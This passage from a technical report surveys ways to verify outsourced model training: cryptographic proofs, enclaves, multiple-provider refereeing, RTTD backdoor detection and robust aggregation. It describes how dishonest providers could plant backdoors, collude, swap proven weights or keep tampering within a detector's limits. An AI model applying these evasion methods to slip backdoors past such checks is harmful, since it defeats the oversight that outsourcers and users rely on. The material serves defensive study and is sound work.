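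3. The provider sends f(10, y), which is −7 + 32y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives −7 and 25, which add up to 18.
4. The outsourcer picks a random y, say 4, where the formula gives 121. It asks the provider to open the commitment at f(10, 4), which is indeed 121, and accepts.

A provider that claimed a total of 20 would have to send some line other than 8 + x in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false line almost certainly gives a wrong value. The provider must then defend a false claim about a shorter sum, which eventually fails the check against the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. Liao and colleagues show that the chance of cheating successfully in this part is at most m·d/|F|, where m is the number of rounds, d the highest power in the formulas and |F| the number of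 values that a random choice can take. Since |F| is about 2^254, the chance is negligible. The guarantee also requires that nobody can forge a commitment, which depends on a standard assumption in cryptography.

In practice the two parties don't need to exchange messages. The provider computes each "random" choice by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't know the choice before it commits. The outsourcer receives one file and checks some short formulas and a few openings.

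To prove a whole run, the prover must also show that each step starts from the committed result of the previous step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, VFT, that folds the proofs of all the steps into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes. VFT also proves that the provider drew its batches from the committed dataset in the agreed way.

Existing proof systems check a whole-number version of the training, not the floating-point arithmetic that the GPU normally performs, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. The outsourcer therefore has to accept a model trained in whole-number arithmetic, which replay doesn't require. In VFT's tests this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2% to 3%, which many customers could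 probably tolerate.

A proof also covers only the claims encoded in its equations. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested a reworked version of the public code for zkLLM, a system for proving that a model's answers were computed correctly. They could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass, because the code didn't tie the weight values to the claim. The mathematics was fine, but an outsourcer relying on that code would have had no protection against a swapped model.

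### What proofs of training cost

In 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running it, and cited a figure of about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving training takes about 500,000 times as much work as the training itself.

Some newer systems reduce the computation needed by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that the committed final model reaches a claimed score on a given set of texts, so the computation doesn't depend on the number of training steps. This is in effect a held-out test on a model that the outsourcer can't see, so it should be just as likely to miss backdoors as any other held-out test. The table gives the most recent figures. The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the rows can't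 be ranked against each other.

| System | What it proves | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA, Liao and colleagues (2025) | One LoRA step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | Under 4 s |
| VeriLoRA, measured again by Xia and colleagues (2026) | One LoRA step, 7 billion parameters | 38–253 s, depending on text length | 12–40 s |
| VFT, Akgül and colleagues (2025) | One LoRA step, model size not reported | 17–31 s | Under 0.2 s for the final proof |
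| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | Score of a finished model, 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | 41–131 s for 512 tokens | Under 0.5 s |

Liao and colleagues measured how long it takes to prove training steps that each use a single example. Each step took 253 seconds to prove, so a small job of 1,000 such steps would take about 70 hours on one GPU. An outsourcer might accept that delay for a medical model, but probably not for routine fine-tuning.

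Xia and colleagues put their VeriLoRA timings at 5,000 to 11,100 times the ordinary step, while the system's designers had reported about 1,000 times. The higher multiple implies an ordinary step of about 0.02 seconds, which looks too short for a whole model of that size, so the multiple is best treated as a rough guide. The two papers also share an author, so the second set of timings isn't an independent check. Still, at any multiple in this range, an outsourcer could replay the entire job many times with the computation needed for one proof. A proof therefore makes sense mainly when the outsourcer isn't allowed to see what it would need for a replay, or when many people want to check the same run.

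Much of the overhead comes from the arithmetic, because GPUs are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers and many proofs use numbers about 256 bits long. The provider must also keep and commit to every intermediate result. For one LoRA step of a 7-billion-parameter model, this required allocating about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fitted on an 80-gigabyte card only because the system handled one layer at a time.

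An older way to save money is to prove only some of the training steps. In *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019), the provider commits to every iteration of training and then proves a few that the outsourcer picks at random. As in a replay audit, committing first keeps the provider from inventing the inputs to the chosen iterations. Sampling brings back the risk of missing a single bad step. The outsourcer checks the proofs before it receives the model, and a blockchain transaction then exchanges the money for the model, so neither side can end up with both.

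### FlashProve and what it leaves out

The fastest recent progress has been in proving inference, which means running a finished model to get an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a committed model produced a given response, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. One H100 processor could prove about 110 tokens a second, or a 1,024-token request in about nine seconds. Checking that proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI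 model really answered you*, reported that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

These figures don't apply to training. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the model's weights, but one commitment serves roughly 16 million requests. Full training changes all the weights at every step, so the provider couldn't reuse a commitment like this. It would also have to prove the backward pass and the optimizer's work. LoRA leaves most of the weights unchanged, so it might benefit more from reusing a commitment.

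A proof of inference also does not show how the provider trained the committed weights. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps a model's advertised size but chooses weights that make it compute no more than a much smaller model would, and the proof still passes. For an outsourcer, FlashProve would be most useful after training, to confirm that a provider who keeps the weights is serving the model that the outsourcer tested.

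Proving training at the largest scale is so far only a plan. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer commit to intermediate results during training and later prove randomly chosen steps, while a monitor on the network between machines shows that the computation took place. The proofs would cover the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic. They estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make it deterministic, but this excludes the cost of making the proofs. They also estimate that a working demonstration is about three years away. Nobody has yet measured the whole system.

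### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. Providers already have commercial reasons to use such hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes it as a way to make customers' data readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy.

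The proof in this case is a signature called an attestation. When a program starts in the enclave, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a secret key tied to that chip. The program can also have the chip sign a short message, such as the fingerprint of a trained model. The outsourcer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the code's fingerprint with the expected one. If both checks pass, the outsourcer knows that this program ran on a genuine chip and reported this model.

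The outsourcer does not know that the program is free of bugs, so somebody has to read the code. It must also trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted a signing key, since a thief could sign reports of training that never happened. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted such keys from Intel's SGX enclaves. This is awkward for the outsourcer because the chip is on the premises of the party it distrusts.

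The other obstacle was speed, because enclaves on ordinary processors are much slower than GPUs and have little memory. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) gives the heavy computation to an untrusted GPU and keeps control of the training in an Intel enclave. The enclave checks the dataset, picks each batch and supplies the random numbers. The GPU computes the gradient, and the enclave applies it to the parameters. The enclave also recomputes randomly chosen steps while the GPU continues training, and it signs the final model only if it finds no mismatch.

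Checking a step can take less computation than doing it. To check a claimed matrix product AB = C, the enclave can pick a random vector r and test whether A(Br) = Cr. For N × N matrices, this test takes on the order of N² operations instead of N³, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass if the random numbers come from a large enough range.

GOAT also limits the damage an attacker can do in one step. The enclave clips every gradient to a narrow range, so a backdoor requires tampering with many steps. By the sampling formula above, a 99.9% chance of catching an attacker who must alter 100 of 10,000 steps requires checking about 7% of them, or about half if altering ten is enough. In tests with known backdoor attacks, GOAT was 2 to 20 times faster than training entirely inside the enclave. Clipping doesn't rule out a cleverer attack that needs fewer steps, and it also constrains honest training.

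AFTUNE, the system of Jin and colleagues (2026), applies the same combination to fine-tuning large models. According to Xia and colleagues, an enclave helps check a sample of the training by replaying it from occasional checkpoints, so the customer can have a proprietary model audited without seeing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites a training slowdown of 11% to 36% for a system of this design, which commits to the values passing between blocks of the model and later recomputes sampled blocks in trusted hardware. Storage is a bigger burden, at 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples for a 14-billion-parameter model. Even so, this looks like a much better choice today than a cryptographic proof for a commercial customer willing to trust a chip maker.

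### Correct training on bad data

A proof or an enclave, like a replay audit, cannot certify that the data were sound, because training run correctly on poisoned data will still pass. GOAT assumes that the data come from an honest user and contain no malicious examples.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes authenticated data, which the party making the proof can't invent or replace, and notes that existing work on proofs of training does the same. This assumption is reasonable when the outsourcer supplies the dataset, because the outsourcer can compute the fingerprint itself, but much less reasonable when a federated client trains on private data, since the client could commit to examples it made up. VFT can bind a dataset to a list of its sources and licences, which records what somebody claimed about the data, but someone still has to check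 whether the list is true.

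## Giving the same job to several providers

An outsourcer that can afford to pay for the training twice can give the same job to two or more providers and compare the results, without needing a proof or a trusted chip. If the job is fully specified and the arithmetic is reproducible, honest providers return identical models, and comparing a few short fingerprints will reveal any disagreement. If the results differ, the outsourcer has to decide which provider to believe.

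The simplest method is a majority vote. Outvoting f dishonest providers takes f + 1 honest ones, so the outsourcer needs 2f + 1 providers in total. With only 2f, the dishonest half could agree on a false result and tie the vote.

Refereed delegation needs only one honest provider. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed it for ordinary computer programs. If two providers begin in the same state and end in different ones, they must first diverge at some step. The outsourcer acts as referee, finds that step, repeats it and drops any provider that got it wrong. An honest provider is never dropped, so f + 1 providers are enough to withstand f dishonest ones.

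Suppose the outsourcer hires three providers, and each is dishonest with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance of a dishonest majority is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The chance that all three are dishonest is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Even two providers and a referee do better than a majority vote among three, because the chance that both providers are dishonest is 1%, and the outsourcer pays for one fewer training run.

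The 2.8% overstates how often a vote produces a wrong result, because two dishonest providers win the vote only if they return the same wrong model. If they act separately, they will probably return different wrong models, and the outsourcer will see three different answers and know that something is wrong. They could return the same wrong model by colluding, or by happening to take the same obvious shortcut, such as returning the starting model untrained.

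### What collusion does to the odds

Both calculations assume the providers are independent, which is hard to check from outside. Two firms may have the same owner, or quietly pass their work to the same subcontractor. Suppose that with probability c all three providers belong to one hidden owner, who is dishonest with probability 0.1, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance of a dishonest majority is then 0.1c + 0.028(1 − c), and the chance of no honest provider is 0.1c + 0.001(1 − c).

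| Chance of a common owner (c) | Dishonest majority | No honest provider |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

A 10% chance of common ownership barely affects the vote, but it makes refereed delegation about eleven times as likely to fail. Hiring more providers doesn't fix this. With a hundred providers and the same 10% chance that one owner controls them all, the failure rate is still 1%. Once the outsourcer has two or three providers, checking that they are separate probably helps more than hiring another. Arun and colleagues give the example of providers that use the same third-party data centre, which could also expose them to the same faults.

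### Trading copies for recomputation

Researchers first applied voting to split jobs, in which many providers compute gradients for one server. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) puts the providers into groups of 2f + 1. Everyone in a group computes the same gradients, and the server takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the winning results. The total is exactly what honest providers would have produced, so the finished model is identical to one trained without an attack. This holds even if the dishonest providers work together and have unlimited computing power.

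Such certainty requires much more computation. Chen and colleagues proved that if the server only combines what it receives, no scheme can recover the exact total despite f dishonest providers with fewer than 2f + 1 copies of each gradient. Protecting against three dishonest providers therefore takes seven times the computation, regardless of the pool's size. DRACO was still faster than the robust aggregation rules it was compared with, in some cases by orders of magnitude, because those rules made the server do slow calculations in every round.

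A server needs fewer copies if it does a little of the work itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) showed that with f dishonest providers, f + u copies are enough if the server recomputes up to f/u gradients, rounded down. With two dishonest providers, the server can request five copies and recompute nothing (voting), request four and recompute up to one gradient, or request three and recompute up to two (refereeing).

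They explain the method with a game. Alice, Bob and Carol know eight numbers in sealed envelopes, two of them are liars, and Dan wants the sum. Dan picks two players who disagree about the total and asks each for the sum of the first four numbers. They must disagree about the first half or the second, so he narrows the disagreement to that half, then to a quarter, and finally to a single number. He opens that number's envelope and exposes at least one liar. Dan opens at most two envelopes and asks 14 questions, instead of the 24 needed to ask everyone for every number.

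If there are two honest players, Dan can dismiss any answer that only one person gives. The liars must then tell the same lie to be believed. That would help them win a vote, but here opening one envelope exposes them both.

### How Verde settles a dispute

Training a large model involves far more data than Dan's game, and even a single training step may require too much computation for the outsourcer to repeat. Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, therefore narrows a dispute twice, first to one training step and then to one operation within it. The outsourcer specifies the model, starting weights, data and settings, and each provider returns a fingerprint of its result. If two fingerprints differ, the dispute proceeds as follows.

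1. Both providers send the fingerprints of the checkpoints they saved during training. The referee finds the last one on which they agree and the first on which they differ.
2. Both providers rerun only the stretch between those two checkpoints, saving new checkpoints at shorter intervals. They repeat this until the stretch is a single training step.
3. Each provider breaks that step into its basic operations, such as matrix multiplications, and sends a fingerprint of a record for each one. The record lists the operation, where its inputs come from and where its outputs go, with fingerprints of both. The referee finds the first record that differs.
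4. The referee inspects the two versions of that record and decides who is wrong.

In a run of 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints at each level, the first comparison narrows the dispute to 400 steps, the second to 20 and the third to one. The providers rerun 400 + 20 steps, or 5.25% of the training. For a run of any length, the share is 1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ and so on, which is always under 6%. With 100 checkpoints per level, it falls to about 1%.

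More checkpoints take more storage. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights alone take a few hundred gigabytes at 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes at 100. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps records twice the size of the weights, so saving those too triples the storage. Fingerprinting every step from the start would avoid the reruns, but it takes about 15 seconds per step for a model of this size.

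The referee often doesn't have to calculate anything in the last stage. If the two records list different operations or connections, the referee checks them against the model's specification. If the records contain different versions of an input that came from the agreed starting checkpoint, only the honest provider can show that its version belongs to that checkpoint. If the input came from an earlier operation, both providers have already agreed on that operation's output, so the referee looks it up.

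The referee recomputes the operation only when the inputs match and the outputs differ. Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split a large operation into smaller ones to narrow the dispute further.

A provider might try to present one version of the step in the first phase and another in the second. Verde prevents this by computing each checkpoint's fingerprint from the fingerprints of all the operations in the step before it. When a provider sends its list of operations, the referee checks that the list produces the fingerprint the provider gave earlier.

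Two providers using RepOps, the reproducible arithmetic described above, would need about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run for a model with a billion parameters on an A100, and about 4.5 times for fine-tuning one with 8 billion. Faster reproducible routines would bring these figures closer to two. Using two providers takes more computation than a sampled audit, but the audit can easily miss a single altered step, which Verde will find if one provider is honest. An outsourcer worried about sabotage should therefore usually prefer a second provider to a larger sample.

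The guarantee fails when every provider is dishonest. If they all return the same wrong model, there is no dispute to settle. If they return different wrong models, the referee eliminates all but one provider and accepts that provider's result.

An honest provider can also lose because of a hardware fault. If its chip silently miscalculates before the other provider starts cheating, the first difference between their results is the honest provider's mistake, and the referee rejects the wrong provider. This matters most in long runs on thousands of processors, where such faults are likely. The honest provider must also stay available for the dispute, so Arun and colleagues say that it needs payment for that as well as for the training.

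### When one attacker files many claims

If anyone can submit a result, one attacker can register under many names and submit a different false result under each. *Dave* (2024), a dispute protocol for general computer programs, treats this Sybil attack as a central problem because an honest provider that had to refute every false result in turn could run out of time or money.

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a knockout tournament between claims. Each participant commits to every intermediate state of its computation and the final one, and participants with the same commitment form a team. With p claims, the honest team plays about log₂ p matches, so it would play about ten against a thousand false claims.

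If providers work in teams, an attacker could also join the honest side and lose on purpose. To prevent this, *Dave* requires every answer to include a proof that it fits the original commitment, so that nobody on the honest team can give a false one. This requires a fingerprint for every committed state, which is burdensome when the state is a large neural network. An outsourcer that chooses its own providers can avoid most of this trouble by hiring only a few.

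### Comparing models that don't match exactly

Refereeing requires honest providers to produce bit-for-bit identical results. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, RTTD, that lets honest providers shuffle the data differently and use different hardware. The outsourcer looks for models that behave unlike the others. The idea is that learning a backdoor as well as the main task changes a model's behaviour more than ordinary randomness does.

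One provider, the primary, trains the whole model in sub-runs of k steps and returns the weights after each. For some of these sub-runs, the outsourcer also sends the starting weights, data and instructions to the other n − 1 providers. The outsourcer then measures the distance between every pair of the n resulting models, which should be nearly the same.

Comparing the weights directly is risky because a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. RTTD normally uses a measure called Zest instead. The outsourcer takes some reference images, hides random parts of each and records how the model classifies the altered images. For each reference image, the outsourcer then fits a linear formula that estimates how much each part contributes to each answer. The coefficients of all these formulas form the model's signature, and the distance between two models is the angle-based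 (cosine) distance between their signatures.

The outsourcer doesn't know which providers are honest, but it assumes a minimum share of them are. With 16 providers and an assumed share of half, 28 of the 120 possible pairs should consist of two honest providers. Honest models differ only by chance, so the distances between the two models in each of these 28 pairs should be similar. The outsourcer sorts all 120 distances and picks the 28 consecutive ones with the smallest variance.

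The outsourcer then looks at the 15 distances from the primary's model to the others. If the primary is honest, seven of them should resemble the 28. The outsourcer checks this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how well two sets of numbers fit a single distribution. It rejects the primary if a mismatch that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It can test the other providers in the same way.

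In the main experiments, eight honest providers trained alongside eight dishonest ones, each with its own backdoor. Three used visible marks, as BadNets did. One warped the image slightly, one reduced its colours, one blended in a faint pattern, and two used versions of a method in which a second neural network generates nearly invisible triggers. The tests covered small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and the much larger ImageNet collection.

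Over 15 runs with various settings, RTTD flagged all 120 dishonest providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. In a smaller test on classifying news articles, it correctly identified the two dishonest providers and the three honest ones. For comparison, a well-known detector that inspects only the finished model missed about half of the backdoored models when the attacker trained on the poisoned examples at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.

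RTTD does worse when honest training is erratic. Accuracy fell to 74% for sub-runs at the start of training, when the weights are random, and a learning rate ten times higher also made the honest models differ more from one another. Jia and colleagues consider this a minor weakness because later training tends to erase an early backdoor, which they confirmed on CIFAR-10. They also tested attackers who knew the method and trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one on partly hidden images. This reduced the distance but never brought it into the range seen among honest models, even when the attackers knew the exact reference images.

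RTTD can work even when most providers are dishonest. It needed about six honest providers to exceed 95% accuracy, whether the total was eight or 22, because its statistical test needs about that many to have enough distances to compare. For groups as small as five, a simpler outlier test separated honest from dishonest providers perfectly, but the researchers chose its threshold to suit their own results and don't claim that it would work elsewhere.

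RTTD can tolerate 16 dishonest providers out of 22 only if they don't cooperate. If they all plant the same backdoor, their models form a tight cluster, which the outsourcer may mistake for the honest one. In a test with ten honest models and five identical backdoored ones, RTTD still identified the culprit. But Jia and colleagues warn that it could make many mistakes once there are as many colluders as honest providers. When providers collude, RTTD therefore needs an honest majority, as voting does.

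Because the outsourcer sends out the copies when the sub-run begins, a colluding provider that receives one could also warn the primary that the sub-run is being checked. If the outsourcer waited for the primary's result before sending the copies, the warning would come too late, but this would add some delay.

Most of the extra computation in RTTD comes from m × k × (n − 1) repeated training steps, where m is the number of replicated sub-runs, k is the number of steps in each, and n is the total number of providers. The CIFAR-10 training had 45 sub-runs, so repeating one of them on 15 more providers adds a third to the total computation. If an attack is confined to a single sub-run, repeating one sub-run has only a 1 in 45 chance of covering it. A 90% chance would require repeating 41 sub-runs, which would add the computation of more than six full trainings even with only eight providers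 in total. RTTD is practical only if the attacker has to keep reinforcing the backdoor, as Jia and colleagues expect.

A newer test suggests that subtler tampering can get past RTTD's comparison. *OVIG* applied the comparison to a language model with 4 billion parameters, using six honest providers and one attacker. The attacker tried to change 100 chosen answers that the model was already unsure about, while keeping its tampering within the limits the comparison allowed. It changed 64% of them, compared with 86% when there was no check.

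This wasn't a full reproduction of RTTD. Jia and colleagues had already said that Zest suits only classification and that text-generating models would need another measure. A few altered answers change a model's overall behaviour much less than a backdoor does. The evidence that RTTD works is therefore good for conventional backdoors in image classifiers but weak for small, targeted changes to language models.

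### Choosing the better of two finished models

Sometimes there is no fixed training procedure to repeat, and the outsourcer has two finished models from rival providers. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, study how the outsourcer can pick the better model when checking predictions is expensive. Their example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact, where each check means making the proteins and imaging them in a laboratory. Two powerful "provers" advise the outsourcer, and at least one is honest.

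Let L be a model's error rate on a known distribution of inputs. For any ε > 0 that the outsourcer chooses, the protocol guarantees, with a probability as close to 1 as it likes, that

L(chosen model) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(better model)

For other measures of error that behave like distances, the factor is 3 + ε. This guarantee is much stronger than an ordinary held-out test can give when both models are very good. If one model errs once in a million inputs and the other twice, a random test needs millions of examples to find even a few errors.

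The protocol avoids this by testing only inputs on which the models disagree. For yes-or-no questions, exactly one model is wrong on each such input. A model with twice the other's error rate is wrong on at least two-thirds of these inputs, however rare disagreements are. By the formulas in the proof, about 430 random disagreements are enough to tell the two models apart with 95% confidence. A smaller gap requires more disagreements, roughly in proportion to 1/ε².

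The hard part is sampling rare disagreements fairly, and the outsourcer needs the provers' help to do it. One prover states the total probability of all the disagreements, and the totals for each half of the possible inputs. If it lied about the overall total, it must have lied about at least one half, and the other prover points out a false one. They repeat this on that half, much as in Dan's game, until one input remains, which the outsourcer checks directly.

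To draw a sample, the outsourcer puts the inputs in order and picks a random number between 0 and 1. A prover adds up the probabilities of the disagreements in that order and names the one at which the running total, as a share of the full total, passes that number. The outsourcer checks the running total by the same halving method, so a prover can't steer the sample towards convenient examples.

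The outsourcer needs on the order of 1 + 1/ε² checks if only it can find out the true answers, but just one if the provers can find them out too. The provers report all the answers, and the outsourcer checks the first one on which they differ and from then on believes whichever prover was right. In the protein example, the outsourcer would run a single experiment in its own laboratory instead of a long series, though the provers would still have to run theirs.

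The main obstacle is the amount of computation the provers must do. For inputs of d bits, a prover that can only query the models may have to try on the order of 2^d inputs, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol with this guarantee can avoid this. Letting the provers read the models' code doesn't solve the problem in general, because an efficient protocol could then be used to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Efficient protocols do exist for special cases, such as models whose answers depend on only a few known input bits.

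The guarantee also covers only average error. When a backdoored model and a clean one disagree only on triggered inputs, the protocol samples exactly those inputs. It will expose the backdoor if the clean model makes almost no errors. But if both models are wrong 5% of the time and the trigger appears once in a billion inputs, their error rates are practically equal, and the outsourcer may well choose the backdoored one.

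## Combining updates by how well they agree

A server that can't check updates one by one can still compare them with one another. Suppose seven contributors propose these changes to one parameter:

0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10, 10

The first five contributors are honest, and their updates average 1.0. The other two are lying, which raises the average of all seven to 3.57. A server that averaged all seven updates would move the parameter more than three times as far as it should.

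Averaging gives every update the same weight, here one-seventh. Blanchard and colleagues showed that no weights fixed in advance are safe. Robust aggregation rules use weights that depend on the updates. Some rules give certain updates zero weight and weight the rest equally. Others give an update less weight the further it lies from the rest. These rules may also reduce or remove the weight of an honest contributor with unusual data.

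### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately. If x_ik is contributor i's proposed change to parameter k, the server uses

g_k = median(x_1k, …, x_nk)

In the example, the median is the fourth of the seven values, 1.1, which gets all the weight. The liars could send ten million instead of 10 and the result would be the same. As long as fewer than half of the contributors are dishonest, the median can't fall outside the range of the honest values.

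The trimmed mean uses more of the updates. For each parameter, the server drops the f̂ smallest and f̂ largest values and averages the others:

g_k = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2f̂)

With f̂ = 2, the server drops 0.8, 0.9 and both 10s, then averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to get 1.1. It has to trim both ends because the false values could be at either one. Here that removes the two lowest honest values, so the result is slightly too high. Trimming only one value from each end would have left a 10 in the average.

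Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed how much accuracy these two rules give up. They point out that a server that always outputs zero is immune to dishonest contributors and also useless, so immunity alone is a poor goal. Suppose that each of n contributors holds m examples from the same source, and that a share α of the contributors is dishonest. For losses with a single, well-defined minimum (strongly convex ones), no method can bring the error below the order of

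(1/√m) × (α + 1/√n)

The trimmed mean achieves this, and so does the median if each contributor holds at least about as many examples as there are contributors. The 1/√n term is sampling error, which shrinks as more contributors join. The α term is the error from dishonest contributors, which shrinks only if their share does. With 100 contributors, 1/√n is 0.1, so ten dishonest ones add about as much error as sampling does.

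That formula leaves out the number of parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that if honest gradients are known only to have limited variance, the error of both rules can grow with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. Better estimators exist, but *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) objected that those available at the time needed computation proportional to the square of the number of parameters, which rules them out for large models.

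### Geometric median and Krum

Handling each parameter separately can also produce an update unlike any contributor's. If three contributors send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). The geometric median and Krum avoid this by treating each update as a single point and measuring distances between points.

The geometric median is the point z that minimises the total distance to all the updates,

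Σ α_i ‖z − x_i‖

where α_i is a starting weight, such as a client's share of the examples. The plain average minimises the total *squared* distance, which is why one remote update pulls it so far. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, proposed replacing the average in federated averaging with the geometric median.

There is no general formula for this point, so the server approaches it in steps with a method that Weiszfeld published in 1937. It starts from a guess v and gives each update the weight

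β_i = α_i / max(ε, ‖v − x_i‖)

The server then takes the weighted average as its new guess and repeats. *FedSECA* (2024) gives the weights in this form, where the small number ε prevents division by zero. An update twice as far from the guess gets half the weight. If the server starts from the plain average of 3.57, each 10 gets about 40% of the weight of an honest update, and the next guess is 2.24. The two guesses after that are 1.55 and 1.25, and later ones gradually approach the ordinary median, 1.1, which equals the geometric median for single numbers.

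Three steps are usual in practice, though in this example they leave a noticeable error. If the server can see only sums of updates, each step needs another exchange with the clients, and Pillutla and colleagues therefore put the price at three times the communication of plain averaging. In return, the server doesn't have to guess how many contributors are dishonest. If they hold a share θ of the weight, and θ is below one half, the geometric median lies no further from the honest average than

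2(1 − θ) / (1 − 2θ)

times the distance of the furthest honest update. In the example θ is 2/7, so the factor is 3.33. Honest updates lie within 0.2 of their average, so whatever the liars send, the result can't be more than 0.67 off. The method is still in use, for instance in *FedReFT* (2025), a system for federated fine-tuning.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects a single update and gives it all the weight. An obvious way to choose would be to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two liars can defeat this. If one sends 61 and the other 11, the average of all seven updates is exactly 11. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server would choose 11. Krum therefore counts only an update's closest neighbours. Its score for update i is

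s(i) = Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖², summed over the n − f̂ − 2 updates closest to x_i

and the server uses the update with the lowest score. With n = 7 and f̂ = 2, each update has three neighbours. The updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 all score 0.06, while 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.14. Each 10 has an identical twin, but its other two neighbours are far away, so it scores about 157. Krum breaks ties in favour of the contributor with the lowest number, so if the list is in order, the server uses 0.9.

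The original guarantee for Krum requires the noise in the honest gradients to be small compared with the gradient itself. For seven contributors, two of them dishonest, the standard deviation must be below about 13.6% of the gradient's size. The honest updates in the example have a standard deviation of 0.14 around an average of 1.0, so even this tidy case narrowly fails. Contributors can reduce the noise by using larger batches, but this takes more computation. Krum also doesn't use the other honest updates, although Blanchard and colleagues discuss repeating the selection to include several of them.

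### How large the error can be

These rules come with different guarantees, which makes them hard to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common measure. Suppose f is less than n/2. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates x_1, …, x_n and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (1/|S|) Σ ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

where the sum runs over the updates in S, x̄_S is their average and |S| is their number. If S is the honest group, the left side is the squared error of the result, and the right side is κ times the variance of the honest updates. A lower κ means a tighter limit on the error. If all the honest contributors send the same update, the variance is zero and the server must recover that update exactly.

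In the example, the honest variance is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04)/5 = 0.02. The median differs from the honest average by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01, which is 0.5 times the variance. The plain average has a squared error of 6.6, about 330 times the variance. The liars could make this ratio arbitrarily large by sending bigger numbers, so the plain average has no finite κ.

The definition covers every group of five because the server can't tell which five are honest. The 0.8 and 0.9 could be false and the 10s genuine, in which case the honest average would be 4.66 and the variance 19.0. The median would then be off by 3.56, a squared error of about 0.67 times the variance. Any κ for the median has to cover this case too.

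This uncertainty also limits what any rule can do. For example, five contributors might send 0 and two might send 1. If the two sending 1 are lying, the honest contributors agree perfectly, so the server must output 0. But if two of those sending 0 are lying, the honest values have an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. An output of 0 then has a squared error of 0.16, which is two-thirds of the variance. In general, κ can't be lower than r = f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues proved the following values, which are upper limits on the error and may be far above the error in practice.

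| Rule | Proven κ, with r = f/(n − 2f) | n = 7, f = 2 | n = 100, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 6.7 | 0.35 |
| Krum (slightly modified) | 6(1 + r) | 10 | 6.3 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 11.1 | 4.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 11.1 | 4.5 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | r | 0.67 | 0.06 |

The modified Krum scores each update by its distances to the n − f nearest updates, including itself. In the example, this breaks the tie in favour of 1.0.

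The warning about large models applies to these formulas even though they don't explicitly include the number of parameters. The variance in them adds up the differences across all the parameters, so it usually grows with their number.

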